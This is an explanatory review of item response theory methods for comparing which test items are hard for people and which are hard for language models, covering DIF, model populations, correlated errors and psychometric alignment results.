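# Comparing human and model task difficulty orderings with item response theory

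## What item difficulty is, and how it can differ between people and models

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that relate a test taker's chance of answering a question correctly to their ability and to properties of the question, such as its difficulty. Educational testers developed it for people and use it to build and score exams such as the GRE and the TOEFL. Since about 2016, AI researchers have also applied it to computer systems, which makes it possible to check whether the same questions are hard for AI models and for people. In this literature, a question or task is called an item, and a test taker can be a person, an AI model, or one run of a model.

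Total scores cannot settle the matter. Suppose that a group of people and a group of models take the same four-item test, with these invented results:

| Item | People who answer correctly | Models that answer correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% |
| 2 | 70% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 70% |
| 4 | 30% | 90% |
| Average | 60% | 60% |

The averages are equal, but the difficulty orderings (the rankings from easiest item to hardest) are exact opposites. Someone who saw only the bottom row would be wrong about every item, because they would expect the models to do well wherever people do well. How far do real orderings diverge, which items cause the divergence, and how does it change what a score means?

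Real items can also differ in difficulty between people and models, though seldom so neatly. Lalor, Wu and Yu (2019), in *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns*, compared people with small neural networks on a task where the test taker decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. One item paired "Two dogs playing in snow" with "A cat sleeps on floor", and the answer key said "contradiction". It was the easiest item for one group of networks but ranked 168th from easiest for people, many of whom answered "neutral". In another item, a girl is unwrapping something, and the second sentence predicts that she will find out what is under the paper. That item ranked 55th for people and 172nd or lower for the networks. The people who answered "neutral" to the first item arguably had a point, since a cat can sleep indoors while dogs play outside,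 so some of the apparent difference between test takers may come from a fault in the item.

### The equations

The simplest IRT model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch and also called the one-parameter logistic or 1PL model, is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the test taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The chance of success depends only on the difference between θ and b. When the two are equal, the formula gives 1/(1 + 1), or one half, so an item's difficulty is the ability at which a test taker has an even chance of success.

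The two-parameter model (2PL) adds a discrimination, a:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The chance of success, plotted against ability, follows an S-shaped curve called the item characteristic curve. The difficulty b sets how far left or right the curve sits, and a sets how steeply it climbs near b. Martínez-Plumed, Prudêncio and colleagues give a good reason to include the extra parameter a in *Making Sense of Item Response Theory in Machine Learning*. Two items can have different values of a even if 10% of a pool of systems gets each one right. If the successful systems are the most capable ones, the item separates strong systems from weak ones and has a high a. If they are scattered through the pool regardless of capability, a is close to zero.

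The three-parameter model (3PL) adds a floor, c, for guessing:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

On a multiple-choice item with four equally tempting options, c would be about 0.25. A test taker whose ability equals b succeeds with probability (1 + c)/2, halfway between the floor c and 1.

Suppose a test taker with ability θ = 1 attempts an item with difficulty b = 0.5 and discrimination a = 2. The gap θ − b is 0.5, and multiplying it by a gives 1. Since exp(−1) is about 0.368, the 2PL chance of success is 1/1.368, or about 73%. If the test taker can also guess, with c = 0.25, the chance rises to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.73, or about 80%.

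Fitting software estimates θ, a, b and c from a grid of right and wrong answers, with one row per test taker and one column per item. It looks for the values that would make that grid most probable. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues use a classic procedure that alternates between estimating item parameters and estimating abilities. It starts with rough abilities, such as the number of right answers, uses them to estimate the item parameters, and then uses those parameters to re-estimate the abilities.

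The fit assumes that a single ability drives the answers, that answers to different items are independent once ability is held fixed, and that test takers respond independently of one another. These assumptions can fail. Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016), in *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*, collected answers from about 1,000 crowd workers to each of 180 sentence pairs from the same sentence task. They found that spotting implication, contradiction and neutrality were three separate abilities, each needing its own scale. They kept 124 of the 180 items after dropping those that fitted badly or failed to separate strong workers from weak ones. They could not build a usable scale for one batch of implication items, so those items have no IRT difficulties to compare.

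### A scale with no fixed zero or unit

Abilities and difficulties have no natural zero and no natural unit. Take any solution of the 2PL equation, multiply every ability and difficulty by a positive number u, add v to each, and divide every discrimination by u. The product in the exponent becomes (a/u) × (uθ + v − ub − v), which is a(θ − b) again. Every predicted probability stays as it was, so no amount of data can tell the two solutions apart. In the worked case, u = 2 and v = 3 turn the ability of 1 into 5, the difficulty of 0.5 into 4 and the discrimination of 2 into 1. The product is still 1 and the chance of success still 73%. (The Rasch equation as written above holds discrimination at 1, which leaves only the shift free.)

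Analysts resolve this with a convention, usually setting the group's average ability to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. Van der Linden and Barrett (2015), in *Linking Item Response Model Parameters*, point out that the same convention has a different effect each time someone fits the equations to a new group. Suppose an item has b = 0 both when fitted to people and when fitted to models. The average person and the average model then each have an even chance of answering it correctly. But if the models are on average two units abler than the people, the item is two units harder for models than for people of equal ability, even though both b values are 0.

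Putting both groups on one scale requires a link, usually a set of anchor items that the analyst assumes work the same way in both groups. This is a strong assumption when the groups are people and models.

Shifting a difficulty scale or stretching it by a positive factor doesn't change the order of the items. So in their 2019 study, Lalor and colleagues compared the two rankings of items rather than subtracting one set of difficulties from the other.

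If one statistical model fits everybody, switching to a stronger group only shifts the scale, but if the new group finds different items hard, the items also change order. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues observe that each system's ability and each item's difficulty depend on the other systems and items in the pool. A difficulty of 1.3 therefore means difficulty for a particular group, estimated alongside a particular set of items.

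Ability estimates have the same limitation. In the 2016 study, Lalor and colleagues placed a neural network on the scales they had fitted to crowd workers. On implication items where all five original annotators had agreed, the network was 96.5% accurate but ranked at about the 45th percentile of the workers, because they found those items easy too. On contradiction items where only four of five annotators had agreed, it was 78.9% accurate but ranked at the 96th percentile. This comparison improves on raw accuracy, but I would put limited weight on the exact percentiles.

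They hold only to the extent that the network finds the same items hard as the workers did. The dogs-and-cat item comes from the same dataset.

### Invariance, and what breaks it

Measurement invariance is the condition that items relate to ability in the same way in every group. Wells, in *Assessing Measurement Invariance for Applied Research*, introduces it with an instrument for estimating perimeters. If a circle and a rectangle have equal perimeters and the instrument gives equal readings, it is invariant. If it overestimates rectangles, nobody can interpret a reading without knowing the shape. For test items, with G standing for the group and the vertical bar for "given", the condition is

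P(correct | θ, G) = P(correct | θ)

An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when test takers of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of success on it. Here people are the baseline, called the reference group, and models are the group compared with them, called the focal group.

DIF is different from a gap in ability between groups, which psychometricians call impact. The tutorial *Checking Equity* gives an example of each without the other. On a 20-item physiology test, male undergraduates averaged 12.70 and female undergraduates 11.92, a statistically significant gap, yet three methods found no item with DIF. (The samples, 246 men and 405 women, were below the 500 per group recommended for the most demanding method, so the methods could have missed a small effect.) In a simulation of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, total scores had exactly the same distribution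 for both groups, even though two of the 20 items were designed to have DIF.

The four-item table at the start resembles the simulation. If, for simplicity, everyone within a group had the same ability, then under invariance equal averages would mean equal abilities and therefore equal success rates on each item. The rates in the table are far apart, so at least some of the items must have DIF. It favors one group on some items and the other group on others, and these differences cancel out in the total.

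Two groups can rank items differently by percentage correct without any differential item functioning (DIF) if the groups differ in ability and the items differ in discrimination. Suppose two items both have difficulty 0, but the first has discrimination a = 2 and the second has a = 0.5. Test takers at θ = −1 answer the first item correctly 12% of the time and the second 38% of the time. For test takers at θ = 1, the figures are 88% and 62%. The first item is therefore harder than the second for the weaker group and easier for the stronger group, even though each item has the same response curve in both groups. When raw percentages give different orderings, researchers should check whether a difference in ability explains this before attributing it to DIF.

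DIF comes in two forms, which can be pictured with two curves for a single item, one for people and one for models. In uniform DIF, the curves are equally steep, but one is further to the right. With a = 1, b = 0 for people and b = 1 for models, a person at θ = 0 succeeds 50% of the time and a model of equal ability succeeds 27% of the time. At θ = 1, the person succeeds 73% of the time and the model 50%. The curves never cross, so the item favours people at every level of ability, though the gap narrows towards the extremes.

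In non-uniform DIF, the steepness of an item's curve differs between groups. Suppose b = 0 for both groups, with a = 2 for people and a = 0.5 for models. At θ = −1, models have a 38% chance of answering correctly and people have a 12% chance. The curves cross at θ = 0, and at θ = 1 people lead by 88% to 62%. Which group the item favours therefore depends on θ. The Rasch model cannot represent non-uniform DIF because it gives every item the same steepness.

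All of this assumes that people and models share one ability on which they can be matched. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, call this concern construct equivalence, which is whether a construct (the quality a test is meant to measure) means the same thing for a language model as for a person. Their examples are personality and values, but the concern also applies to skills. If an algebra item was in a model's training data, the model may reproduce the answer from memory, and its success is then poor evidence of skill in algebra.

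### Three things called "human difficulty"

So far "difficulty for people" has meant a number estimated from people's answers. Researchers also use the phrase for a difficulty rating assigned by experts, a difficulty level inferred from the school grade in which pupils meet the material, or the time people need to complete an item. These measures can rank the same items differently.

Multiplying two seven-digit numbers on paper is primary-school work, but it takes minutes and mistakes are easy to make. A short trick question takes seconds to answer, but most people may get it wrong. A question asking for a definition from a graduate course counts as advanced, but people who took the course can answer it immediately. Almost everyone else fails, so the question's estimated difficulty depends mainly on who took the test.

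Advance judgements also sort real items only roughly. In their 2016 study Lalor and colleagues assumed that items on which the five annotators had split four to one would be harder than the unanimous ones. Among the contradiction items they kept, the estimated difficulties ran from −2.8 to 0.7 for the unanimous set and from −1.8 to 1.3 for the split set. The shift is in the expected direction, but with so much overlap the label is a weak guide to any one item. (Different workers answered each set, and the researchers fitted the sets separately, so even this comparison assumes that the two crowds were about equally able.)

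*Checking Equity* describes a similar result for item bias. Content experts reviewed a 78-item science test for fifth graders in Utah and picked out one item as potentially biased between boys and girls. The statistical analysis did not flag that item, but it flagged nine others. This evidence concerns bias and bears only indirectly on difficulty, but it is a reason not to substitute expert opinion for response data.

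A model's difficulty ordering could therefore match human solving times closely and human error rates poorly, or vice versa. A claim that models "find hard what people find hard" is incomplete unless it specifies which measure it refers to.

### From fairness in exams to language models

Frederic Lord, at the Educational Testing Service in the United States, and Rasch, in Denmark, developed IRT independently in the 1950s and 1960s. DIF analysis developed alongside it as a way to find test items that were unfair to groups of people, such as women, ethnic minorities or students still learning the language of the test. A pupil who understands percentages can get a mathematics item about tipping a waiter wrong because they know "tip" only as the end of an object.

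A DIF result is a reason to inspect an item, but not always to remove it. On a Czech medical school admission test, women did better than men of equal ability on an item about childhood illnesses. The faculty kept the item because doctors need to know about these illnesses.

Two groups brought IRT to machine learning in 2016. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues fitted it to 128 classifiers, programs that sort data into categories, and treated each data point as an item. Lalor and colleagues, who describe themselves as the first to introduce IRT to language processing, used human answers to build a scale and then place a system on it. Human answers are expensive, and no crowd will work through tens of thousands of items, so for the 2019 study Lalor and colleagues trained an artificial crowd of 1,000 small networks for each task. They gave the networks different amounts of training data and corrupted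 some of the labels so that some networks would be weak and others strong.

Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation Examples are not Equally Informative*, applied IRT to the public leaderboard for SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering benchmark, with 161 systems and 11,873 items. IRT gave more stable rankings of the systems than accuracy did, especially on small samples of items. Rodriguez and colleagues also allowed discrimination to be negative, which happens when stronger systems do worse on an item than weaker ones, and treated negative values as a sign of an error in the answer key. *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory* (2021) applied IRT to 29 datasets and 18 models to find out which datasets could still separate strong models. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) continues this work.

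Between 2016 and 2021, the meaning of "difficulty" in AI evaluation changed with the source of the responses. A hard item on the 2016 scale was one that crowd workers tended to get wrong, whereas the 2021 leaderboard estimated difficulty only from the responses of question-answering systems, so its hard items were the ones those systems tended to miss.

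## Choosing the test takers and collecting their responses

A difficulty estimate describes the group whose responses it is based on, so the choice of test takers affects the result. Before comparing people with models, a researcher has to choose the people, the models and the conditions in which both work, and then score every attempt as 1 or 0.

### Choosing the people

Most studies reuse answers that someone else collected. *Psychometric Alignment* (He-Yueya, Ma and colleagues, 2024) used pupils' answers to multiple-choice mathematics questions on the learning platform Eedi. The pupils were in England and mostly aged 11 or 12. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) took difficulty values for human test takers from four exam datasets. In one, which contains questions from the US medical licensing exam, more than 300 medical students had answered each question.

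The test takers' ability has to suit the difficulty of the items. Mathematicians would get nearly every Eedi question right, and 11-year-olds would get nearly every medical question wrong. Either way, the success rates would be too close together to rank the items.

Expert time is also expensive. METR, a research non-profit, tests models on 228 software tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR typically collected about four attempts per task from software engineers. Four attempts allow only five possible success rates, too few to estimate an IRT difficulty precisely. METR instead records how long the successful attempts took and substitutes an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks without valid timings.

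Gaps in the data narrow the group further. He-Yueya and colleagues needed at least 150 pupils for stable estimates, so they drew 150 of the 2,287 Eedi pupils, all of whom had answered all 50 questions in the test set. Pupils who answer every question may differ from those who don't, and all of these pupils had chosen to use the platform.

### Matching the conditions

METR gives people and models the same instructions, the same place to enter an answer and the same automatic scorer. Researchers who reuse exam data cannot match conditions this closely, so they leave out some items. He-Yueya and colleagues excluded questions with graphs or diagrams because most models at the time could not read images. Li and colleagues removed questions that depend on figures from the reading and writing part of the SAT, the US college admission test. Their comparisons therefore cannot show whether figures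 are harder for people or for models.

Tools can change the difficulty order of the items as well as the overall score. A calculator makes a long multiplication trivial but barely helps with a proof, so giving one only to the models would create a difference in ordering unrelated to the models themselves. Limits on time and length can have a similar effect. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and capped each answer at 1,024 tokens (fragments of words). On a test of skill, a cap like this could cut off a model partway through a long solution, much as a strict time limit would stop a slow student.

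Researchers must also decide whether to present items together or in separate conversations. Separate conversations stop one answer from influencing the next, but *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that IRT's independence assumption is not about memory between items. Two items that depend on the same obscure fact would violate the assumption even if they were presented separately.

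Scoring can also introduce errors. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, first graded multiple-choice answers with a program that looked for the first letter. The program misread wordy answers, and its figure for Llama 4 Maverick was off by 26 percentage points. Chen then regraded all the answers. In an IRT analysis, an error like this would make items look unusually hard for wordy models.

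### Turning several runs into one score

Models usually generate text with some randomness, so two runs of the same model can give different answers. A researcher can keep one run per item, take the majority result of several, or count the item as solved if any run succeeds.

These rules can order items differently. Suppose each of ten models has a 50% chance of solving item A on any run, while five of the models always solve item B and the other five never do. With one run per model, the expected success rate is 50% on both items. If each model gets five runs and one success is enough, the expected rate on item A rises to 97% and the rate on item B stays at 50%. People usually get one attempt at an exam question, so an "any success" rule for models compares their best result over several attempts with a person's result on a single attempt.

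Rounding also discards information. In data from the language app Duolingo, where learners had met the same word many times, He-Yueya and colleagues averaged each learner's results for a word and rounded the average, so five correct translations out of ten counted the same as ten out of ten. The alternative is to keep the proportions, and *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version of IRT that uses success probabilities instead of 1s and 0s. Adding 50 test takers with probabilities to 100 with right-or-wrong scores improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 with right-or-wrong scores.

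Models do not always reproduce their results exactly, even at zero temperature, the setting that minimizes randomness. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected one response per item at this setting and repeated the collection for some items. The median disagreement between repeats was 2.8% of items on one benchmark and 25% on another, where the score depended on whether an answer's similarity to a reference passed a threshold. Much of the second figure may therefore come from the scoring method. One model's answers also differed from those it gave two months earlier on 34% of items, far more than the variation between repeats would explain, so the company serving it had probably changed something without changing the model's name.

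### Building a population of models

IRT requires many test takers of differing ability. Researchers have assembled them by testing many different models, running one model many times, or prompting one model to play many different people.

A pool of different models contains real differences in ability, because the models vary in size, age and training. Li and colleagues fitted the Rasch model to 21 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5. He-Yueya and colleagues ran 10 models 15 times each and treated the 150 runs as separate test takers, to match their 150 pupils.

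Repeated runs of one model differ only because of randomness in its output, so they can show how reliably the model solves each item but contain almost no variation in ability. In *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran each of eight model configurations 536 times on 15 fraction problems that 536 middle-school students had answered. They prompted the models only to give a typical student's answers. On a scale where the students' abilities had a standard deviation of 1.00, the abilities across runs of one configuration, Gemini 3.0 Flash without extended reasoning, had a standard deviation of 0.03.

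Researchers have tried to add the missing variation by prompting models with personas, but short descriptions add little. When Li and colleagues told models to answer as a weak, average or strong student, accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point. GPT-5 scored 92.4% on SAT mathematics with no persona and 91.4% as a weak student. He-Yueya and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 personas of young children for a vocabulary test, and in one version the answers varied so little that the researchers could not fit an IRT model.

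More detailed personas work better. Zhou and colleagues listed five skills, such as borrowing from a whole number, and told the model which ones each simulated student had mastered. In one condition they assigned each skill at random, and in another they assigned combinations of skills in the proportions estimated for the real students. The table gives the standard deviation of ability for five of the eight configurations.

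| Model | No skill profile | Random profiles | Profiles in students' proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasoning | 0.96 | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash, no reasoning | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Real students | 1.00 | | |

A model's scores can vary about as much as students' scores even when its response patterns are much less diverse. Without profiles, Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly matched the students' standard deviation, but its 536 runs produced only 5 distinct patterns of right and wrong answers, and 64% of the runs had perfect scores. The students produced 267 patterns. Random profiles raised the model's count to 133.

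The persona method also changes what is measured, because the model's errors are evidence of how it expects students to perform rather than which items are hard for it. A model playing a student who can't borrow from whole numbers is predicting where such a student would fail, and it may have no trouble with those items itself. In the last column of the table, the mix of profiles comes from the same students that the simulation is supposed to resemble, so some of the resemblance is built in.

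None of these groups is a random sample from a defined population. Human samples are often unrepresentative too, but a researcher can name the population, such as all candidates for a licensing exam, and ask how the sample differs from it. The population of models is much less clear. It could include every model ever released or only the strongest ones, and researchers would have to decide whether to count each modified copy separately. In practice, they use the models available to them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used models on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many developers' models. Of their 192 models, 36 came from Alibaba and 6 from Anthropic, so an item that Alibaba's models tend to fail would look harder than it would if those proportions were reversed.

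### How little repeated runs add

IRT software treats every row of responses as a separate test taker. If 20 rows come from the same model, the software will overstate how much evidence there is.

Repeated runs by one model on the same task can have similar outcomes. Nguyen and Fithian grouped METR's runs by model and task, and found that in 83% of the groups the runs either all succeeded or all failed. The expected figure would be about 60% if the runs were independent and METR's usual type of success curve were correct.

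Runs can agree this often without influencing one another. METR's curve predicts success from the model and the time a task takes people, so it gives a model the same chance on any two tasks of equal length. Suppose it predicts 50% for two tasks on which the model's real chances are 95% and 5%. Six runs on either task would all agree only about 3% of the time if the chance were 50%, but about 74% of the time at the real chances. The excess unanimity therefore reflects strengths and weaknesses on particular tasks that the curve leaves out. Nguyen and Fithian allow for it with a correlation between runs of the same model on the same task, which gives less weight to model-task pairs with many runs.

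A formula from survey sampling, due to the statistician Leslie Kish, gives a rough idea of what repeated runs are worth. If n runs come in groups of m per model, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between two runs of the same model on an item, the effective number of independent test takers is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 6 models, 20 runs each and a within-model correlation of 0.8, the effective sample size is 120 / (1 + 19 × 0.8) = 120 / 16.2, or about 7.4. The 120 rows contain about as much information on an item's difficulty as 7 independent models run once each. One run from each of the 6 models would already give an effective sample size of 6. More runs per model would hardly help, since the effective sample size can't exceed 6 / 0.8, or 7.5.

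This calculation assumes that the six models are independent. If runs of different models were correlated at 0.1, the denominator would increase by 100 × 0.1, because each run would be correlated with 100 runs from other models. The effective number would then fall to 120/26.2, or about 4.6.

### Errors that different models share

Different models learn from overlapping text, and many are modified versions of the same original. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on average, compared with the 13% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard with 71 models, the figure was 60%, compared with 33% by chance.

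On the first leaderboard, sharing a base architecture raised agreement between models by about 8 percentage points, and sharing a developer raised it by about 7. More accurate models also agreed with each other more, even after allowing for these links. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

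Test takers who have nothing in common can still choose the same wrong option if it is tempting, so agreement on wrong options does not prove dependence. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a test item chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Without human answers to the same items, it is hard to know how much of this agreement comes from the options and how much from the models.

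*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) comes closer to a comparison with people. Nine models from seven families did the same sentence task that Lalor and colleagues used, on items that 100 people had already labeled. Kohli took the majority human label as the correct answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by Kish's formula the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. On this and two related datasets, simulated panels of ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes.

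To check whether the models were simply failing on items that are hard for people, Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement. The average correlation fell to 0.06, so difficulty for people explains little of the overlap. But the models may share a difficulty ordering of their own, which human disagreement would not reveal. A comparison between people and models is meant to find that ordering, and an IRT fit to the models would count it as item difficulty. The figure of 2.2 is therefore too low as a count of test takers for IRT. Correlation harms the fit when it remains after accounting for difficulty and ability, as when a family of models fails together on an item that equally able models pass.

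Correlations between pairs of models can still miss some joint failures. Chen tested 67 models from 21 developers on 330 mathematics problems and found that all 67 failed the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. A calculation based on every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the 95% interval for the true rate is 3.0% to 8.1%, and some of the 17 may have faulty answer keys. Still, the result suggests that all available models fail the same item more often than the pairwise correlations imply.

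### Few test takers and many items

School exams can have thousands of test takers and a few dozen items. Studies of models often have the reverse, and the estimates suffer. If all N test takers had the same known ability and a proportion p of them solved an item, the standard error of its Rasch difficulty would be

1 / √(N × p × (1 − p))

For an item that half of the test takers solve, the standard error of the estimated difficulty is 0.16 with 150 test takers, 0.44 with 21 and 0.76 with 7. Difficulties often lie between about −2 and 2, so with 7 test takers many neighboring items could easily swap places in the ordering by chance.

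The error in an item's estimated difficulty grows as its success rate approaches 0% or 100%, and at those extremes there is no finite estimate. Suppose 20 test takers of ability 0 all solve an item. The probability of this result would be 38% if the item's difficulty were −3, 87% if it were −5, and 99.9% if it were −10. The fit always improves as the difficulty falls, so there is no best value. If everyone fails, the fit always improves as the difficulty rises. Items at the same extreme may still differ in difficulty, but these responses cannot be used to rank them.

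Saturated items, which nearly every model solves, are common in tests written for people. In the study by Li and colleagues, items solved by more than 90% of the 21 models (at least 19) made up 36% of a Cambridge English reading test, 46% of SAT reading and writing, 55% of SAT mathematics and 76% of the medical licensing exam.

When every test taker answers every item, a Rasch fit gives the same difficulty to all items with the same number of correct answers. Twenty-one models can therefore produce at most 20 different finite difficulties, one for each count from 1 to 20. Of the 667 items in the medical dataset, about 504 had 19, 20 or 21 correct answers. The items that all 21 models solved have no finite difficulty, and the others in this group share at most two values, so there is very little to rank.

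The failures that do occur may come from a few weak models. On SAT mathematics, the two Llama 2 models scored 23% and 27%, while every other model scored at least 73%. The ranking of the easier items probably depends heavily on which ones those two old models happened to get wrong.

Discrimination is even harder to estimate. If an item perfectly separates the stronger models in a pool from the weaker ones, steeper curves keep fitting it better, and its estimated discrimination grows without limit. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked how much this matters on their safety benchmarks, where a "correct" response is the one the benchmark rewards, such as refusing a harmful request. They removed items on which all the models gave the same result, randomly split the models into two halves and fitted the 2PL to each half. Then they took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and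 looked up the same items' discrimination in the other.

On average over 10 random splits, those items kept only 28% of their discrimination on the benchmark AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. Many had ranked at the top partly by luck, which did not carry over to the other half.

### What better methods can repair

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reduced the problem with priors, which are assumptions about plausible parameter values that pull extreme estimates toward more typical ones. With priors, the top 25 items kept 68% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench. Retention measures consistency rather than accuracy, and a strong enough prior could produce perfect retention by giving every item the same value. This is unlikely to explain the retention here, because Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that most of their estimates barely changed. However, random halves share model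 families. An Alibaba model in one half usually has closely related models in the other, so the halves may agree more than two unrelated pools would. Splitting the pool by developer would be a stricter test.

Repeated runs are easier to handle. A researcher can combine them into one proportion per model and item, or fit a correlation as Nguyen and Fithian do. To estimate margins of error, the researcher can resample whole models or families instead of single runs (often called clustering). The intervals will then be wider and reflect the uncertainty more accurately, though they are unreliable with only a handful of families.

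Choosing a more varied pool may help only a little, because models from different families can still make similar errors. When Kohli kept only the most accurate model from each of the seven families, the effective number of votes fell from 2.2 to 1.9, partly because the panel was smaller and partly because the most accurate models tended to fail on the same items. Each of the three most correlated pairs in the full panel combined models from different families.

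These repairs leave some problems unsolved. Weighting cannot make a pool of models representative of a population that nobody has defined, so the safest claims are about the models actually tested. Statistics also cannot settle whether a score means the same thing for a model as for a person. If every model solves an item, a prior will give the item a finite difficulty, but that number will come from the prior rather than the responses. Adding weaker models would produce some failures on such items, but the resulting order would describe what is hard for weaker models and may differ from the order for the strong models the researcher set out to study.

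## Measuring how far the two orderings agree

Once people and models have answered the same items, a researcher can fit the same IRT equation to each group's answers separately. Every item then has one difficulty for people and another for models, and the researcher calculates the correlation between the two sets. In July 2024, He-Yueya and colleagues named this measure psychometric alignment. They fit the Rasch equation and use the Pearson correlation:

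r = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(mᵢ − m̄) / √(Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² × Σ(mᵢ − m̄)²)

Here hᵢ and mᵢ are the difficulties of item i for people and for models, and h̄ and m̄ are the averages over all items. The result is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie on a falling one, and near 0 if there is no linear relation.

Fitting the two groups separately puts their item difficulties on different scales, but the researcher can still correlate them without anchor items to link the scales. If three items have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 for people and 2, 4 and 6 for models, r is exactly 1.

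When everyone answers every item, Rasch difficulties put the items in the same order as the plain percentages of correct answers. IRT changes the order only if people answered different sets of items, or if the equation includes discrimination or guessing. The Rasch equation therefore doesn't solve the earlier problem that the two orderings can disagree without any DIF when items differ in discrimination and the groups differ in ability.

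### Pearson and rank correlation

The main alternative to Pearson's correlation is Spearman's rank correlation, which applies the same formula to the ranks of the difficulties. It measures agreement in order and ignores the distances between difficulties. Rudvik and Månsson (2018), in *Evaluation of surrogate measures of insulin sensitivity*, show simulated data in which one quantity always rises with the other, but along a curve. Spearman's correlation for these data is 1, while Pearson's is 0.78.

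However, ranks exaggerate small differences. Suppose five items have difficulties of −2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 2 for people, and the same difficulties for models except that the values −0.1 and 0.1 are swapped. Pearson's correlation is 0.995 but Spearman's is only 0.6, even though the swap could easily be due to chance.

Pearson's correlation is more vulnerable to extreme items than Spearman's. *What can go wrong when observations are not independently and identically distributed* reports a simulation that added one distant point to 100 unrelated observations. The further away the point lay, the more it raised Pearson's correlation, but it hardly affected Spearman's. Adding many such points raised both.

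Neither Pearson's nor Spearman's correlation changes if every item becomes harder by the same amount. When Zhou and colleagues gave Mistral Small 3.2 random skill profiles, the item difficulties for its simulated students had a Pearson correlation of 0.73 and a Spearman correlation of 0.74 with those for real students, but the items were 2.82 units harder on average, a very large gap. For DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning, switching from random profiles to profiles in the students' proportions raised Pearson's correlation from 0.75 to 0.78, but it also raised the typical error in an item's difficulty from 1.07 to 1.67 units. Such discrepancies don't matter for comparing orderings, but they would matter to a test developer who wanted to use the simulated difficulties in place of real ones.

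### Testing the measure on simulated students

He-Yueya and colleagues first tried psychometric alignment on simulated students, where they knew the correct result. They drew difficulties for 50 items, generated responses from two groups of 200 students using the Rasch equation, and repeated each setup 20 times. To create DIF, they swapped difficulties so that some items had different true values in the two groups.

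| Items with DIF, out of 50 | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.81 |
| 50 | 0.37 |

With no DIF, the correlation stayed at about 0.95 when one group was a full unit less able on average. The simulation covered only items of equal discrimination, so this result may not hold when discrimination varies.

If the 50 difficulties had been reassigned entirely at random, the average correlation would have been close to 0. The correlation was 0.37, so the swaps must have preserved part of the original order.

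He-Yueya and colleagues also built an artificial population from the Eedi mathematics data to show why total scores are not enough. They shuffled each pupil's right and wrong results among the questions. Every pupil kept the same total score, but the correlation between the questions' difficulties before and after shuffling was only 0.07.

Shuffling guarantees a result like this because it gives every question about the same expected success rate, so the shuffled population has no real difficulty ordering. A correlation near zero between people and models could arise because the models have no real ordering either, or because they find different questions hard than people do. One way to tell which is to split the models into two halves and check whether both halves produce similar difficulties.

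### Results on three datasets

The comparison with language models used three sets of human data, with 50 test items from each. The Eedi questions were the mathematics items described earlier. WordBank contains parents' reports of which words their children, aged 16 to 30 months, can say, so a "correct" response means the child says the word. The Duolingo data come from English speakers learning Spanish.

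As a human control, He-Yueya and colleagues drew 20 more samples of people for each dataset and correlated the item difficulties estimated from them with those from the original sample. As a random control, they generated answers that were right 25% of the time on Eedi, where questions have four options, and 50% of the time on the other two datasets.

On Eedi they also tested the ten-model pool described earlier. Of their tests, this one comes closest to comparing the models' own difficulty ordering with that of pupils, and the pool fell far short of the human control.

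The other tests asked a model to play individual people, such as an 11-year-old girl eligible for free school meals. In one version, the model answered in that role. In another, it first considered whether such a pupil could solve the problem, then answered. The most structured version told it to give a plausible wrong solution if the pupil would probably struggle. The table shows the best result for each model at a temperature of 0.7.

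| | Eedi | WordBank | Duolingo |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in each sample | 150 | 150 | 500 |
| Human control | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Random control | 0.05 | −0.09 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4 (fewer prompts tested) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

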